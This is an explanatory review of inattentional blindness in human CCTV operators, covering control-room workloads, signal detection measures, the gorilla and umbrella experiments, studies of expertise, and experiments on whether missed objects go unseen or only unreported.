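# Inattentional blindness in people who watch surveillance video, and the limits of human monitoring

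## What surveillance operators do and how their detection is measured

Inattentional blindness is the failure to report a visible, unexpected object or event because attention is on something else. Psychologists have studied it mostly in laboratories. In the best-known experiment, many viewers counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. The failure matters in surveillance because police forces, councils, shops and railways employ people to watch video for signs of trouble and rely on them to notice things nobody told them to expect.

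An operator is a person who watches live surveillance video or checks alerts raised from it. Much of the research on operators comes from Britain, which adopted closed-circuit television (CCTV) early and on a large scale. The Police Foundation (2017) cites estimates ranging from 1.85 million to 5.9 million cameras in the country. Baillie (2019), in *Behind the Camera*, notes that most studies of control rooms date from 1990 to 2005, so their figures mostly describe rooms without modern video-analysis software.

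### The work

Control rooms vary a good deal in size. One under the Trocadero Centre in London had a wall of 120 monitors showing streets and parks across the West End, and staff checked them around the clock. Baillie studied a council control centre in northern England that had 128 cameras in five towns, where operators also answered alarms from elderly and disabled residents.

Most people picture the job as watching live video for trouble that nobody has reported yet, which is usually called proactive surveillance. Keval and Sasse (2010), in *Not the Usual Suspects*, observed this work in 13 control rooms and interviewed 38 operators and 13 managers. The operator has no fixed target, and a shift may bring a pickpocket, a fight, a fire or nothing at all. Some workplaces, such as airports, give specific guidance on what counts as suspicious. Others just tell operators to "look out for incidents",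 according to *See no evil*, a review of the psychology of surveillance work by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues. Operators then rely on experience, recent crime in the area and sometimes prejudice, and young men in hooded sweatshirts get a large share of their attention. Many operators speak of a "sixth sense" for trouble, which may well reflect real learning but is hard to teach or check.

Tracking a described person differs from other monitoring tasks because the operator knows the target from the start. For example, a shop may radio in a description of a shoplifter, and the operator has to find that person among the other shoppers and follow them from camera to camera. This can take up all of the operator's attention. Psychologists use the term "primary task" for the task that holds an observer's attention when something unexpected appears, and tracking is an obvious example.

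*Assessing the impact of CCTV* (Gill and Spriggs, 2005), an evaluation for the British Home Office, drew on 462.5 hours of observation in 13 control rooms. The observers logged an incident each time an operator actively watched any target for a minute or more. Outside contacts such as the police, shops and pubs prompted 26 per cent of these incidents, and operators picked out the other 74 per cent themselves.

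Operators also search recordings after the event, when they know that something happened and have some idea of where and when. Searches took 18 minutes on average on one digital system that Gill and Spriggs examined, compared with 40 minutes on an analogue one. Detectives value this work highly. Hodgetts and colleagues cite a Scotland Yard review in which police had used camera footage in 86 of 90 murder cases over a year, and the footage was key to solving 65 of them. Footage of an event that the operator missed live may therefore still help to convict someone, though by then it is too late to send help.

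Operators' newest task is checking alerts from a detector, which is software that analyses video and flags specified objects or events. The operator looks at the picture, decides whether the alert is real and chooses a response.

### Many cameras, long shifts and few incidents

Keval and Sasse concluded that control rooms had too many cameras and too few operators, and that their design had not improved in a decade. One room in the Home Office evaluation showed 148 cameras on ten monitors. Hodgetts and colleagues cite a figure of up to 175 cameras for a single operator, from the control-room study that Gill's team ran alongside that evaluation, and other research that found up to 50 screens to watch at once. These figures are upper limits and a poor guide to the typical room. But they show that an operator responsible for 175 cameras cannot be watching them all, since most of the feeds are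 not on any screen at a given moment.

Operators work long shifts, mostly eight or twelve hours in the control rooms that Gill and Spriggs describe. Hodgetts and colleagues report that a typical pattern in Keval and Sasse's study was four 12-hour day shifts in a row, two days off and then four 12-hour night shifts. Some employers set lower limits. A co-founder of one monitoring firm wrote in the trade magazine Intersec (2020) that the firm's maximum shift was nine hours.

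Much of that time passes without incident. In a 2004 study by Smith, which Hodgetts and colleagues also review, operators on a British college campus monitored 11 cameras around the clock for three weeks, more than 5,500 hours of video, and detected no incidents. Staff passed the time with newspapers and crosswords. Town centres are busier, but the type of camera makes a large difference. In three of the Home Office control rooms, operators spotted 17 incidents live on fixed cameras in over 108 hours, or about one every six hours. In rooms with cameras that operators could turn and zoom, the average was more than 100 incidents in 48 hours, or about two an hour.

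Gill and Spriggs attribute that gap partly to boredom, because operators can only watch a fixed camera's picture, and partly to crowding, because each wall monitor served 13 to 17 fixed cameras but usually only two to five movable ones. The gap therefore doesn't measure a difference in how much was happening on the streets. Similarly, in Smith's three empty weeks, perhaps nothing happened on the campus, or perhaps things happened and nobody noticed. A count of detections cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it leaves out whatever operators missed.

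### Different ways to miss an event

An operator can miss an event for several reasons, and the remedy depends on which one was at work.

Some misses have nothing to do with the operator. Seven of the systems in the Home Office evaluation could not fully cope with night-time lighting, and two of them produced night-time pictures so dark that they were almost useless. Cameras that swept an area automatically sometimes turned away in the middle of an incident. Misses with these causes are not inattentional blindness, which requires that the object be visible.

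Suppose the picture is good and an operator is following a shoplifter through a crowded square. If a man climbs onto a ledge with a banner, in full view on the same screen, and the operator does not notice him, that is inattentional blindness. Hodgetts and colleagues offer a real case, in which campaigners from the British group Fathers 4 Justice got past security at Buckingham Palace and other London landmarks while dressed as superheroes. For this to count as inattentional blindness, the campaigners would have to have been on a screen that someone was watching while attending to something else. The review gives no evidence that they were on a watched screen or that the person watching was attending to something else.

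Change blindness is the failure to notice that a scene has changed, either during an interruption or gradually. For example, somebody might remove a bag from beside a bench while an operator is on a 20-second phone call. When the operator looks back, the picture shows an ordinary bench, and only a comparison with the earlier view would reveal the change. In inattentional blindness, by contrast, the operator misses something that is visible in the current picture.

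The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection or slowing of response as a watch goes on. An operator who would spot someone climbing a depot fence at the start of a night shift may spot them late, or not at all, a few hours in. The decline can begin much sooner. Hodgetts and colleagues cite a laboratory task in which performance dropped within 10 or 12 minutes.

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Suppose two rested operators check views of a closed shop for intruders, one at a site where break-ins are common and the other at a site that has one a year. The second operator is more likely to miss an intruder, even in the first minute of the shift. Rare targets and long hours usually occur together in control rooms, so their effects are easy to confuse, but shorter shifts would not remove the prevalence effect because intruders would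 still be rare.

Finally, the operator may be looking at the wrong screen. For example, an operator watching a teenager in a hooded sweatshirt on one monitor may miss a stabbing on another. Missing it doesn't show a poor ability to notice events, because the operator never looked at the stabbing. Eye-movement recordings help distinguish this from inattentional blindness, in which people can look straight at an object and still fail to report it.

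These causes can combine. A tired operator at a quiet site may be watching the wrong monitor when a rare intruder appears, and no one can tell from the miss alone which cause was responsible.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

There is a further complication, which is that an operator who reports nothing may have seen the event perfectly well. Researchers deal with this by testing people on video in which they already know what happens. Typically they cut the video into clips, some with an event and some without, and ask after each one whether anything was there. Every answer falls into one of four classes:

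| | Observer reports an event | Observer reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Event in the clip | Hit | Miss |
| No event in the clip | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of clips with an event that the observer reports. The miss rate is the rest, 1 − H. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of clips without an event in which the observer reports one anyway. Signal detection theory, the standard method for analysing such answers, turns H and FA into two measures:

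d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The first measure, d′ ("d prime"), is sensitivity, or how well an observer can tell whether something was there, regardless of how readily they say yes. A d′ of zero means that the observer reports events just as often when there are none as when there are some. The second, c, is the criterion, or how much evidence an observer needs before saying that something was there. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to report, a negative c means they report readily, and zero means they lean neither way.

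The formulas follow from a simple model. Each clip gives the observer some amount of evidence that an event occurred. For clips without an event, the evidence follows a normal curve centred at 0. For clips with an event, it follows a curve of the same width centred higher, at d′. The observer reports an event whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff, k. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, z(FA) is −k and z(H) is d′ − k. Subtracting z(FA) from z(H) cancels k and leaves d′, so in this model a change in willingness to report does not alter measured sensitivity. The formula for c gives k − d′/2, the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint between the two curves.

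The miss rate is not enough to compare operators because it leaves out false alarms. In a hypothetical example, Asha and Ben each watch 100 clips that contain a theft and 1,000 that do not. Both report 50 of the thefts, so both have a miss rate of 50 per cent, but Asha raises 23 false alarms and Ben raises 310.

| | Hit rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 50% | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
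| Ben | 50% | 50% | 31% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Asha, with a neutral criterion | 84% | 16% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |

Ben has trouble telling thefts from ordinary shopping. Asha tells them apart well but reports an incident only when she is nearly certain. If her supervisor persuaded her to report anything that looked more like theft than not, her misses would fall from 50 to 16 without any improvement in her ability to see, but her false alarms would rise from 23 to about 160. The same instruction would help Ben much less. He needs a clearer picture, fewer distractions or more practice.

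Like Asha, real operators have reasons to be cautious. In the Home Office evaluation, police control rooms sometimes reprimanded operators for using direct telephone lines, and operators resented close questioning about what they had seen. Operators reported only a quarter of the crime-related incidents to the police. The incidents they watched but did not report included an attempt to break into a metal shed and a man wielding a knife in a bar. Counting misses from the police log would have wrongly classed these as failures to see. More recent work in Newark, New Jersey, also suggests that operators use discretion. Piza and Moton (2023), in *Proactive monitoring and operator discretion*, modelled how long operators there watched a target and whether they reported incidents that would have justified a police response. The operator's rank and gender, and whether the camera covered a commercial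 area, were among the influences on these decisions.

Both measures have limits. Estimates from a handful of events are rough, and a hit rate of exactly 0 or 100 per cent has no finite z, so researchers have to adjust it before calculating either measure. A low d′ does not by itself show inattentional blindness, because fatigue or a blurred picture can also lower it. To identify the cause, an experimenter has to vary one condition, such as the difficulty of the primary task, and hold the others steady. Researchers cannot do this in a working control room. They also cannot fully count misses and correct rejections there, because nobody has a complete record of what happened in front of the cameras.

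## Why people miss visible objects while attending to something else

In 1975 the psychologists Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen used staged films to test what people notice while they concentrate on something else. Because they had staged the scenes, they knew exactly what was in them, unlike researchers in a working control room. One film showed two people playing a hand-slapping game, and the other showed three men passing a basketball. Neisser and Becklen used a half-silvered mirror to show one film on top of the other. Viewers had to follow one game and press a button at each slap or pass in it.

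*Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) describes films of a hand-slapping game and a basketball game in which odd events interrupted play. The hand-slappers stopped to shake hands, and later they passed a small ball back and forth. One of the basketball players threw the ball out of the game, and the players pretended to pass it for 20 seconds. In the last film, women replaced the men for 20 seconds. Only one of the 24 viewers mentioned the handshake unprompted, and three more mentioned it when questioned. Nobody mentioned the missing ball unprompted. Half of the viewers gave no sign of having noticed any of the four events.

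In the best known of Neisser's later films, which overlaid two basketball games, a woman carrying an open umbrella walked across the screen for about four seconds. Only six of 28 viewers following one team reported her, even when the experimenters asked directly. People who watched with no task always noticed her, so she was easy enough to see.

Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, who coined the term "inattentional blindness", used a simple display. A cross appears briefly on a screen, and the viewer judges which of its arms is longer. On the fourth trial, another object, such as a small black square, appears with the cross, and the experimenter then asks whether the viewer saw anything else. On the final trial, the viewer ignores the cross and looks only for the extra object. Mack and Rock measured inattentional blindness by subtracting the share of people who noticed the object on the fourth trial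 from the share who noticed it on the final one. This excludes people who could not have seen the object anyway.

About 25 per cent of viewers missed the object when they were looking at the cross and the object appeared to one side. When Mack and Rock swapped the positions, so that the object appeared where the viewers were looking and the cross was to the side, about 75 per cent missed the object. Viewers did notice some meaningful things, such as their own name, which they usually noticed unless one letter was wrong.

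### The gorilla experiment

Many psychologists found Neisser's films interesting but doubted that they revealed much about ordinary vision, because people don't normally see transparent figures overlaid on one another. Simons and Chabris therefore filmed two versions with the same actors in the same place. In the overlaid version, they made the players and the unexpected figure partly transparent. In the live version, one camera filmed everyone together, so people blocked each other from view as they normally would.

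Each film lasted 75 seconds and showed two teams of three, one in white shirts and one in black, passing basketballs in front of a bank of lifts. After about 45 seconds, either a tall woman with an open umbrella or a shorter woman in a gorilla suit walked through the players, taking five seconds to cross. Viewers followed one team and counted either all of its passes, which was the easy task, or kept separate counts of its bounce passes and its passes through the air, which was the hard task.

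Simons and Chabris tested 228 people in 16 conditions, which combined two kinds of film, two unexpected figures, two teams and two counting tasks. They discarded the results of 36 people, including 14 who already knew about such experiments and nine who lost count. That left 192 observers, 12 in each condition. After writing down their counts, the observers answered up to four questions, which began with whether they had noticed anything unusual and ended with whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman carrying an umbrella) walk across the screen.

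Overall, 46 per cent missed the unexpected figure. Not one of these 88 people remembered it when asked about it by name, and several refused to believe it had been there until they saw the tape again. The miss rates varied widely between conditions:

| Film and unexpected figure | Easy task, white team | Easy task, black team | Hard task, white team | Hard task, black team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
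| Overlaid, umbrella woman | 42% | 8% | 67% | 58% |
| Overlaid, gorilla | 92% | 33% | 92% | 75% |
| Live, umbrella woman | 0% | 42% | 17% | 42% |
| Live, gorilla | 58% | 17% | 50% | 42% |

Each condition had only 12 people, so a single person changes its result by about eight percentage points, and comparisons that pool several conditions are more reliable. Overlaying the films did make the figures harder to notice, as the doubters suspected, and 58 per cent of viewers missed them in those films. But 33 per cent also missed them in the live films, where nothing was transparent.

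In the version that later became famous, the gorilla stops among the players, faces the camera and thumps its chest. This was a side test with 12 more people, who counted the white team's passes. Half of them missed the gorilla, though it was on screen for nine seconds.

Simons and Chabris found only a weak relationship between noticing the gorilla and the size of a person's counting error (an average correlation of 0.15). This suggests that the people who noticed it were not simply the ones who had stopped counting properly.

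### What makes a miss more likely

In the gorilla films, people were much more likely to miss the gorilla when its colour differed from that of the team they were following. The gorilla was black, and 73 per cent of people following the white team missed it, compared with 42 per cent of those following the black team. The umbrella woman wore pale colours unlike those of either team, and the team people followed made little difference to how many missed her (31 per cent against 38 per cent). In many search tasks, by contrast, an object that differs from everything else is the easiest to find.

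Steven Most and colleagues studied inattentional blindness with plain shapes on a computer screen. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on missed medical findings, describes the method. Viewers count how often the black shapes bounce off the edges of the screen and ignore the white ones, or the other way round. After a few trials, an unexpected object drifts across. People tracking black shapes noticed a dark grey object more often than a light grey one, while people tracking white shapes noticed the light grey one more often. When the object was a bright red cross, the only coloured thing on the screen, about 30 per cent of viewers still missed it.

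These experiments leave it unclear whether people notice an object because it resembles what they are following or because it differs from what they are ignoring. A dark grey shape does both when the viewer is tracking black shapes and ignoring white ones. Either way, noticing depends on how the object looks and on the observer's attentional set, the features or kinds of event that the observer is prepared to notice. This set can involve meaning as well as appearance. *The influence of attention set working memory capacity and expectations* (Kreitz, 2015) reports that people more often notice objects related in meaning to the ones they are attending to.

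An attentional set can impair people's response to an unexpected object even when the object matters to their task. *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop* (Simons and Schlosser, 2017) describes a driving simulator in which drivers used signals of one colour to decide which way to turn. When a motorcycle appeared unexpectedly, 7 per cent of drivers hit it if it was that colour, compared with 36 per cent if it matched a colour they had been ignoring. Some of these drivers saw the motorcycle but braked too late, and two never braked.

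One experiment suggests that people can miss a crime in the same way. Viewers watched a video of a busy shopping centre in which somebody stole a shopping bag. Wulff and Thomas (2021), in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, report that 81 per cent of those counting blue shirts missed the theft, compared with 62 per cent of those counting shopping bags and 10 per cent of those who just watched. Counting bags directed attention to the kind of object the thief took, but whether viewers had a counting task made more difference than what they counted.

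People also tend to miss more when the task is harder. In the gorilla experiment, 36 per cent of people with the easy count missed the unexpected figure, compared with 55 per cent of those with the hard count. The usual explanation is that attention has a limited capacity and a demanding task leaves less of it for anything else. However, most of this difference came from the overlaid films, in which the miss rate rose from 44 to 73 per cent. In the live films it rose from 29 to 38 per cent, which could easily be chance. Practice seems to make the task less demanding. When Neisser's viewers had two practice trials before the umbrella woman appeared, 52 per cent missed her, compared with 79 per cent without practice.

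Expectation affects what people notice so strongly that it limits how psychologists can run these experiments. Once people have noticed an odd object or answered a question about one, they start looking for others, and Mack and Rock's viewers typically noticed the extra object as soon as they had a hint that something might appear. A researcher can therefore surprise each person only once, which helps to explain why so many of the samples are small. However, Wulff and Thomas cite an experiment in which 13 per cent of people still missed an unexpected object on the fourth trial that contained one, after the experimenters had told them to watch for such objects.

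Hults and colleagues give a medical example of how instructions affect what people notice. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions missed the lesions in 21 of them. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion in the same scans missed them in only four or five patients on average. This is probably not pure inattentional blindness, since a doctor reading a scan always half expects to find something wrong.

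People can even miss the thing they are searching for when the search unexpectedly becomes easier. Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues (2025), in *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness*, asked 25 people to find a circle among rings that each had a tiny gap. Over 32 trials, they missed the circle 37 per cent of the time. On trial 33, the researchers made the gaps five times wider so that the circle stood out, but 36 per cent of people still said there was no circle. On later trials with the wide gaps, misses fell to 5 per cent.

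Ernst and colleagues think that people kept using a strategy suited to the hard search. They call the result a form of inattentional blindness, although it does not fit the usual definition, because everyone expected the circle and finding it was their only task. The evidence is also limited, since the 36 per cent represents only nine of 25 people. If the result is replicated, a clearer picture may not help straight away. An operator who has spent half the night searching murky footage for intruders might miss an obvious one just after the floodlights come on.

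### Looking without noticing

In Mack and Rock's experiment with the swapped positions, viewers were most likely to miss the object when it appeared at the centre of their gaze. This counts against the simplest explanation for all these misses, that people were looking somewhere else.

The eye-tracking studies that Wulff and Thomas review give more direct evidence. People with a distracting task were as likely as people without one to look near the unexpected object, or straight at it, but they often failed to report it. Looking toward the object was clearly not enough for them to report it, though this doesn't settle whether their brains registered anything of it.

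People can miss an object even when they are attending to the place where it appears. Mack and Rock found that people were more likely to notice an object inside the area they were attending to than outside it, which suggests that attention selects places. But in the basketball films the unexpected figure crossed the path of the ball more than once, and in the overlaid versions the ball sometimes passed through the umbrella woman. Viewers following the ball must have been attending to the place where she was. Simons and Chabris concluded that people attend to objects and events rather than to positions. An eye tracker in a control room could therefore show that an operator had looked at the right part of the right screen, but not that the operator had noticed what was there.

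### Tests outside the laboratory

People doing a real job might notice more than people counting passes, who have no reason to care about a gorilla. Researchers have tested this, but misses in real settings are harder to interpret. Hults and colleagues set out three conditions for a fair test: the object must be wholly unexpected, people must be able to do their task without detecting it, and the researchers must either ask directly whether people saw it or observe an action that leaves no doubt. Many medical studies fail to meet at least one condition. In one, surgical staff who were counting how often an instrument was used could not remember how many swabs remained at the surgical site, but they probably expected swabs to be there.

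Christopher Chabris and colleagues based their test on a criminal case. In 1995 a Boston police officer, Kenny Conley, chased a murder suspect past a spot where other officers were beating an undercover colleague whom they had mistaken for the suspect. Conley said he had not seen the beating. A jury convicted him of perjury and obstruction of justice, and he received a 34-month sentence, but a court later overturned the conviction on technical grounds.

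Researchers had students jog for three minutes behind a runner, about nine metres back, and count how often he touched his head. About eight metres from the path, two people pretended to beat up a third, with kicking, punching and shouting, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Study suggests police officer wrongfully convicted for missing the ‘obvious’*. At night, 65 per cent of the joggers missed the fight, and in daylight 44 per cent did.

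Darkness makes a fight harder to see, so the night-time figure reflects poor visibility as well as inattention. The daytime runs are a better test of inattention, especially because the researchers also varied the counting task. Wulff and Thomas report that 72 per cent of joggers noticed the fight when they had nothing to count. Joggers who kept separate counts for the runner's left and right hands were much less likely to notice it. This supports the idea that a harder task causes more misses, which the live basketball films had left in some doubt. The results also show that a person can plausibly run past a beating without noticing it, though they cannot establish what Conley himself saw. Simons and Schlosser add that none of the joggers stopped to help, so judging by their actions would have wrongly suggested that they had all missed the fight.

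The fight posed no danger to the joggers, but an earlier laboratory test gave little support to the idea that people are better at noticing things that could harm them. Players of a computer game learned over eight minutes that missiles from rectangles of certain colours did more damage, and they got better at dodging those missiles. However, they were no more likely to notice an unexpected object when it was one of the dangerous colours.

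Simons and Schlosser tested whether people would notice a more serious threat at a police academy in Illinois. They asked 100 trainees and 75 experienced officers to carry out a simulated traffic stop of a driver, played by an actor, who had failed to halt at a stop sign. A pistol lay in full view on the dashboard in front of the passenger seat. Anyone who saw it had to respond, for example by asking the driver about it or drawing a weapon, so noticing was easy to score. Fifty-eight per cent of the trainees and 33 per cent of the officers missed it. To check for false reports, the researchers also asked afterwards about drug paraphernalia, which the car did not contain, and nobody claimed to have seen any.

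The driver was polite in about half of the stops and hostile in the rest. Officers missed the gun in 29 per cent of the polite encounters and 38 per cent of the hostile ones, and for trainees the figures were 55 and 61 per cent. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Hostility might have a larger effect in a real stop, since everyone at the academy knew they were safe. They also knew the academy's director was watching, which may have made them concentrate on procedure. Few people leave a gun on the dashboard, so officers had little reason to look for one there. But police training teaches people to watch for weapons, which makes the misses more surprising than those in the gorilla experiment.

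Radiologists are a closer match for surveillance operators because they search images for a living. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) asked 24 of them to scroll through stacks of lung scans and find nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into five of the 239 images in the last stack. Twenty of the 24 did not report it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked directly at its location.

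A gorilla on a lung scan meets the strict conditions for inattentional blindness because no radiologist could have been looking for one. But the result is less alarming than it sounds, since gorillas have no bearing on a diagnosis and ignoring irrelevant shapes is part of the job. The traffic stop is better evidence that people miss things that matter to them, although the scans show more clearly that trained searchers can look straight at something large and fail to notice it.

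### Whether expertise helps

Expertise should help, because a skilled person finds the primary task easier, which ought to leave more attention for everything else. The police study fits this explanation, since experienced officers know the routine of a traffic stop by heart, whereas trainees still have to think about where to stand and what to say. A study by Daniel Memmert also fits. He showed the gorilla film to 24 undergraduates and 24 basketball players with about 12 years' experience. Nine of the players missed the gorilla, compared with 16 of the students.

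Among the 75 officers, who averaged 12 years on patrol, years of experience had almost no relationship with noticing the gun (a correlation of 0.08). This suggests that experience itself does not protect people from inattentional blindness.

Results in other professions have been quite different. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 samples totalling 1,153 people, including police officers, radiologists, paramedics and military personnel who monitor CCTV. In one of the medical studies, viewers watched a simulated operation in which the patient's head moved and a catheter leaked. Certified anaesthetists missed these problems more often than medical students did (68 per cent against 39 per cent). In another, experienced nurses treating a simulated patient missed more of the warning signs than nurses with less than two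 years' experience. The radiologists did only slightly better than untrained observers. Four of the 24 radiologists noticed the gorilla, and none of the 25 untrained observers did.

On average, 56 per cent of experts and 62 per cent of novices missed the unexpected object. Ekelund and colleagues estimated that experts' odds of noticing it were about a third better than novices' (odds ratio 1.33, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.78 to 2.28). That interval includes a moderate advantage for experts, no advantage and a slight disadvantage. Experts also had no clear advantage when the object was relevant to their own field.

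The studies disagree so much that their average can hide important differences between them. Some of the comparisons were also weak, such as one between fourth-year and second-year chiropractic students, who may not differ much in skill. The typical study was far too small. Ekelund and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect of this size would take more than 1,000 people, while the median study had 73.

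They suggest the effect is weak because experts may do a task better without finding it any less demanding. In the lung-scan study the radiologists found only 55 per cent of the nodules, so the search was still hard for them and probably left little attention to spare. If this is right, expertise should help most with tasks that become automatic, which may be why it seemed to help people counting basketball passes or conducting a routine traffic stop.

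Expertise can also make people worse at noticing some things, because experts learn what to ignore. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked 40 professional analysts and 40 novices whether pairs of fingerprints matched. The last pair contained an image of a gorilla. For half of the participants, it was a small figure near the edge of a print, and the analysts and novices noticed it about equally often. For the other half, it was made of thickened ridges and covered nearly the whole print. Nine of the 20 novices noticed the large gorilla, but only two of the 20 analysts did, even though the analysts spent about twice as long on the comparison.

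Thick ridges usually mean that somebody pressed hard. They don't help identify whose finger it was, so analysts learn to ignore them. The analysts were also far better at the task itself, getting 93 per cent of their answers right compared with 69 per cent for the novices. The gorilla result needs some caution because the groups were small and the analysts were about 20 years older on average. The difference in noticing the gorilla was also not statistically significant when counting only people who mentioned it before the researchers asked. Still, an attentional set built over years seems a better explanation than age alone, which would not easily explain why the analysts did worse only with the large gorilla.

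General mental ability does not seem to protect people from inattentional blindness. Kreitz calls the evidence on individual differences "mixed and murky", with some studies linking noticing to working memory and larger ones finding no link. Hults and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis of 38 articles, which found little evidence that standard tests of cognitive ability predict who will notice an unexpected object. Hiring operators based on such tests might select people who are better at dividing their attention between known tasks, but probably not people who notice more unexpected objects.

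Hults and colleagues suggest that training could still help by changing what people search for. A police officer who has learned to check the dashboard at every stop is more likely to find a gun there, because the dashboard is now one of the places where the officer expects one.

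## Whether missed objects are unseen or only unreported

Most experiments on inattentional blindness rely on what people say afterwards. A viewer who answers "no" when asked about a gorilla may never have consciously seen it, which is how most researchers interpret the answer. The viewer may instead have seen the gorilla but forgotten it before the question came, or had a faint impression that didn't seem clear enough or odd enough to report.

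If control room operators never see an event, questioning them won't reveal it. If they see events but forget them, they need to report them at once. If they have a faint impression of an event but don't mention it, a more specific question might bring it out.

### Questioning people who noticed nothing

Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested for under-reporting in five online experiments. They recruited about 25,000 people and kept about 19,000 after excluding those who did badly at the primary task or gave incomplete data. Each person had one critical trial, in which an unexpected object could appear.

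The researchers made two changes to the usual method. After asking whether people had noticed anything, they asked everyone about the object's location, colour or shape, and told them to guess if they didn't know. In three of the experiments they also showed some people no extra object but asked them the same questions. This gave a false-alarm rate, which earlier studies had almost never measured.

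In Experiment 1, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, a task taken from Mack and Rock. The cross appeared for a fifth of a second, and on the fourth trial a vertical red line appeared with it, near the left or right edge of the display. Of 374 people, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Sixty-eight of the 107 (63.6 per cent) chose the correct side, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Among people who said they had noticed something, 97 per cent chose correctly.

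A preference for answering "left" could distort these percentages, so the researchers also calculated d′. Among those who had denied noticing anything, 73 per cent answered "left" when the line was on the left, and 46 per cent did when it was on the right. Treating these as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate gives a difference in z of 0.71. The researchers divided this by √2, the standard adjustment for a choice between two places, because such a choice is easier than a yes-or-no judgement. This gave a d′ of 0.51 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.85), which is above zero but well short of good vision.

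Participants in Experiment 2 answered a question about the line's colour instead of its location, and Experiment 3 repeated the location test with many more people. The last two experiments used a bounce-counting task like Steven Most's. The unexpected object was a circle or triangle that took five seconds to cross the screen.

| Experiment | Unexpected object | Share who denied noticing it | Correct answers among those people |
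|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 29% (107 of 374) | Side 63.6% |
| 2 | Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | 28% (234 of 844) | Colour 58.5% |
| 3 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 31% (1,634 of 5,296) | Side 55.8% |
| 4 | Black or white shape, 5 seconds | 57% (560 of 977) | Colour 65.4%, shape 54.1%, side 52.0% |
| 5 | Orange or green shape, 5 seconds | 29% (2,339 of 8,069) | Colour 52.5%, shape 54.5%, side 50.6% |

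The colour result in Experiment 4 is weaker evidence than it looks. As in Most's experiments, people tended to miss objects in the colour they were ignoring, so anyone who realised this could work out that an object they had missed was probably that colour. Indeed, about 80 per cent of the people who had seen no extra object guessed the colour opposite to the one they were following.

Experiment 5 removed this clue by having everybody follow white squares and making the object orange or green. People who denied noticing the object then did only slightly better than chance on colour and shape, and no better than chance on location. With 2,339 people, the researchers could be fairly sure that the advantage was real, but it was small in the experiment most like surveillance video, in which objects usually stay in view for several seconds.

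### A cautious criterion

Experiment 5 also shows how reluctant people are to say that they noticed something. Of those who saw a display with an extra object, 71 per cent said yes. Of the 2,761 who saw no extra object, 7.2 per cent said yes anyway, or 7.3 per cent after a standard correction for extreme values. The formulas for sensitivity and criterion then give:

z(0.71) ≈ 0.55 and z(0.073) ≈ −1.45

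d′ = 0.55 − (−1.45) = 2.0

c = −½[0.55 + (−1.45)] = 0.45

A c of 0.45 means that people wanted noticeably more evidence than a neutral observer would before they said yes. If they had kept the same sensitivity but used a neutral criterion, the model predicts that misses would have fallen from 29 per cent to 16 per cent and false alarms would have risen to 16 per cent. Caution therefore accounts for nearly half of the misses in this model. The people who missed the object through caution had evidence that favoured its being there, but not enough for them to report it, so this doesn't mean that they saw it clearly and kept quiet.

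Nartker and colleagues suggest several reasons for this caution. People may be unsure whether they saw anything, or whether what they saw counts as unusual. They may worry that the experimenter will ask them to identify it, or that admitting they noticed it would show they had been neglecting the counting task. People were no less cautious when they had longer to look. The criterion was 0.31 in Experiment 2, where the line appeared for a fifth of a second, and 0.85 in Experiment 4, where the shape was visible for five seconds.

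One of the paper's reviewers, whose comments the journal eLife published with it, doubted that signal detection theory suits this kind of question. The reviewer pointed out that with a hit rate of 71 per cent, c would be zero only if 29 per cent of the people who had been shown nothing claimed to have noticed something, which is hard to imagine. Nartker and colleagues replied that the theory works well far beyond faint signals, and that false alarms were already surprisingly common (11 per cent in Experiment 2). The reviewer's figure also overstates the problem because it holds the hit rate fixed. A person who becomes readier to say yes will score more hits as well as more false alarms, which is why the neutral figure above is 16 per cent. That is still more than double the actual rate, and no one has shown that people could be persuaded to answer so freely about something they did not expect.

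### What a group's answers show about one person

The most important objection is that a d′ above zero, calculated from pooled answers, does not show that any particular person saw anything. Because each person gave only one set of answers, the researchers combined them and analysed them as if they came from a single observer, whom they call a "super subject". In Experiment 1, all 107 people may have had a weak trace of the line, or 29 may have known where it was while the other 78 guessed, half of them correctly. Either would produce about 68 correct answers.

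The reviewer preferred the second reading and used it to correct the rates of inattentional blindness. Moving those 29 people into the group who noticed the line lowers the rate in Experiment 1 from 28.6 to 20.9 per cent. The same correction lowers the rate by 4.7 percentage points in Experiment 2, 3.6 in Experiment 3, and 0.3 to 2.6 in Experiment 5, depending on the feature. On this view, yes-or-no questions slightly overstate inattentional blindness, but much of it remains.

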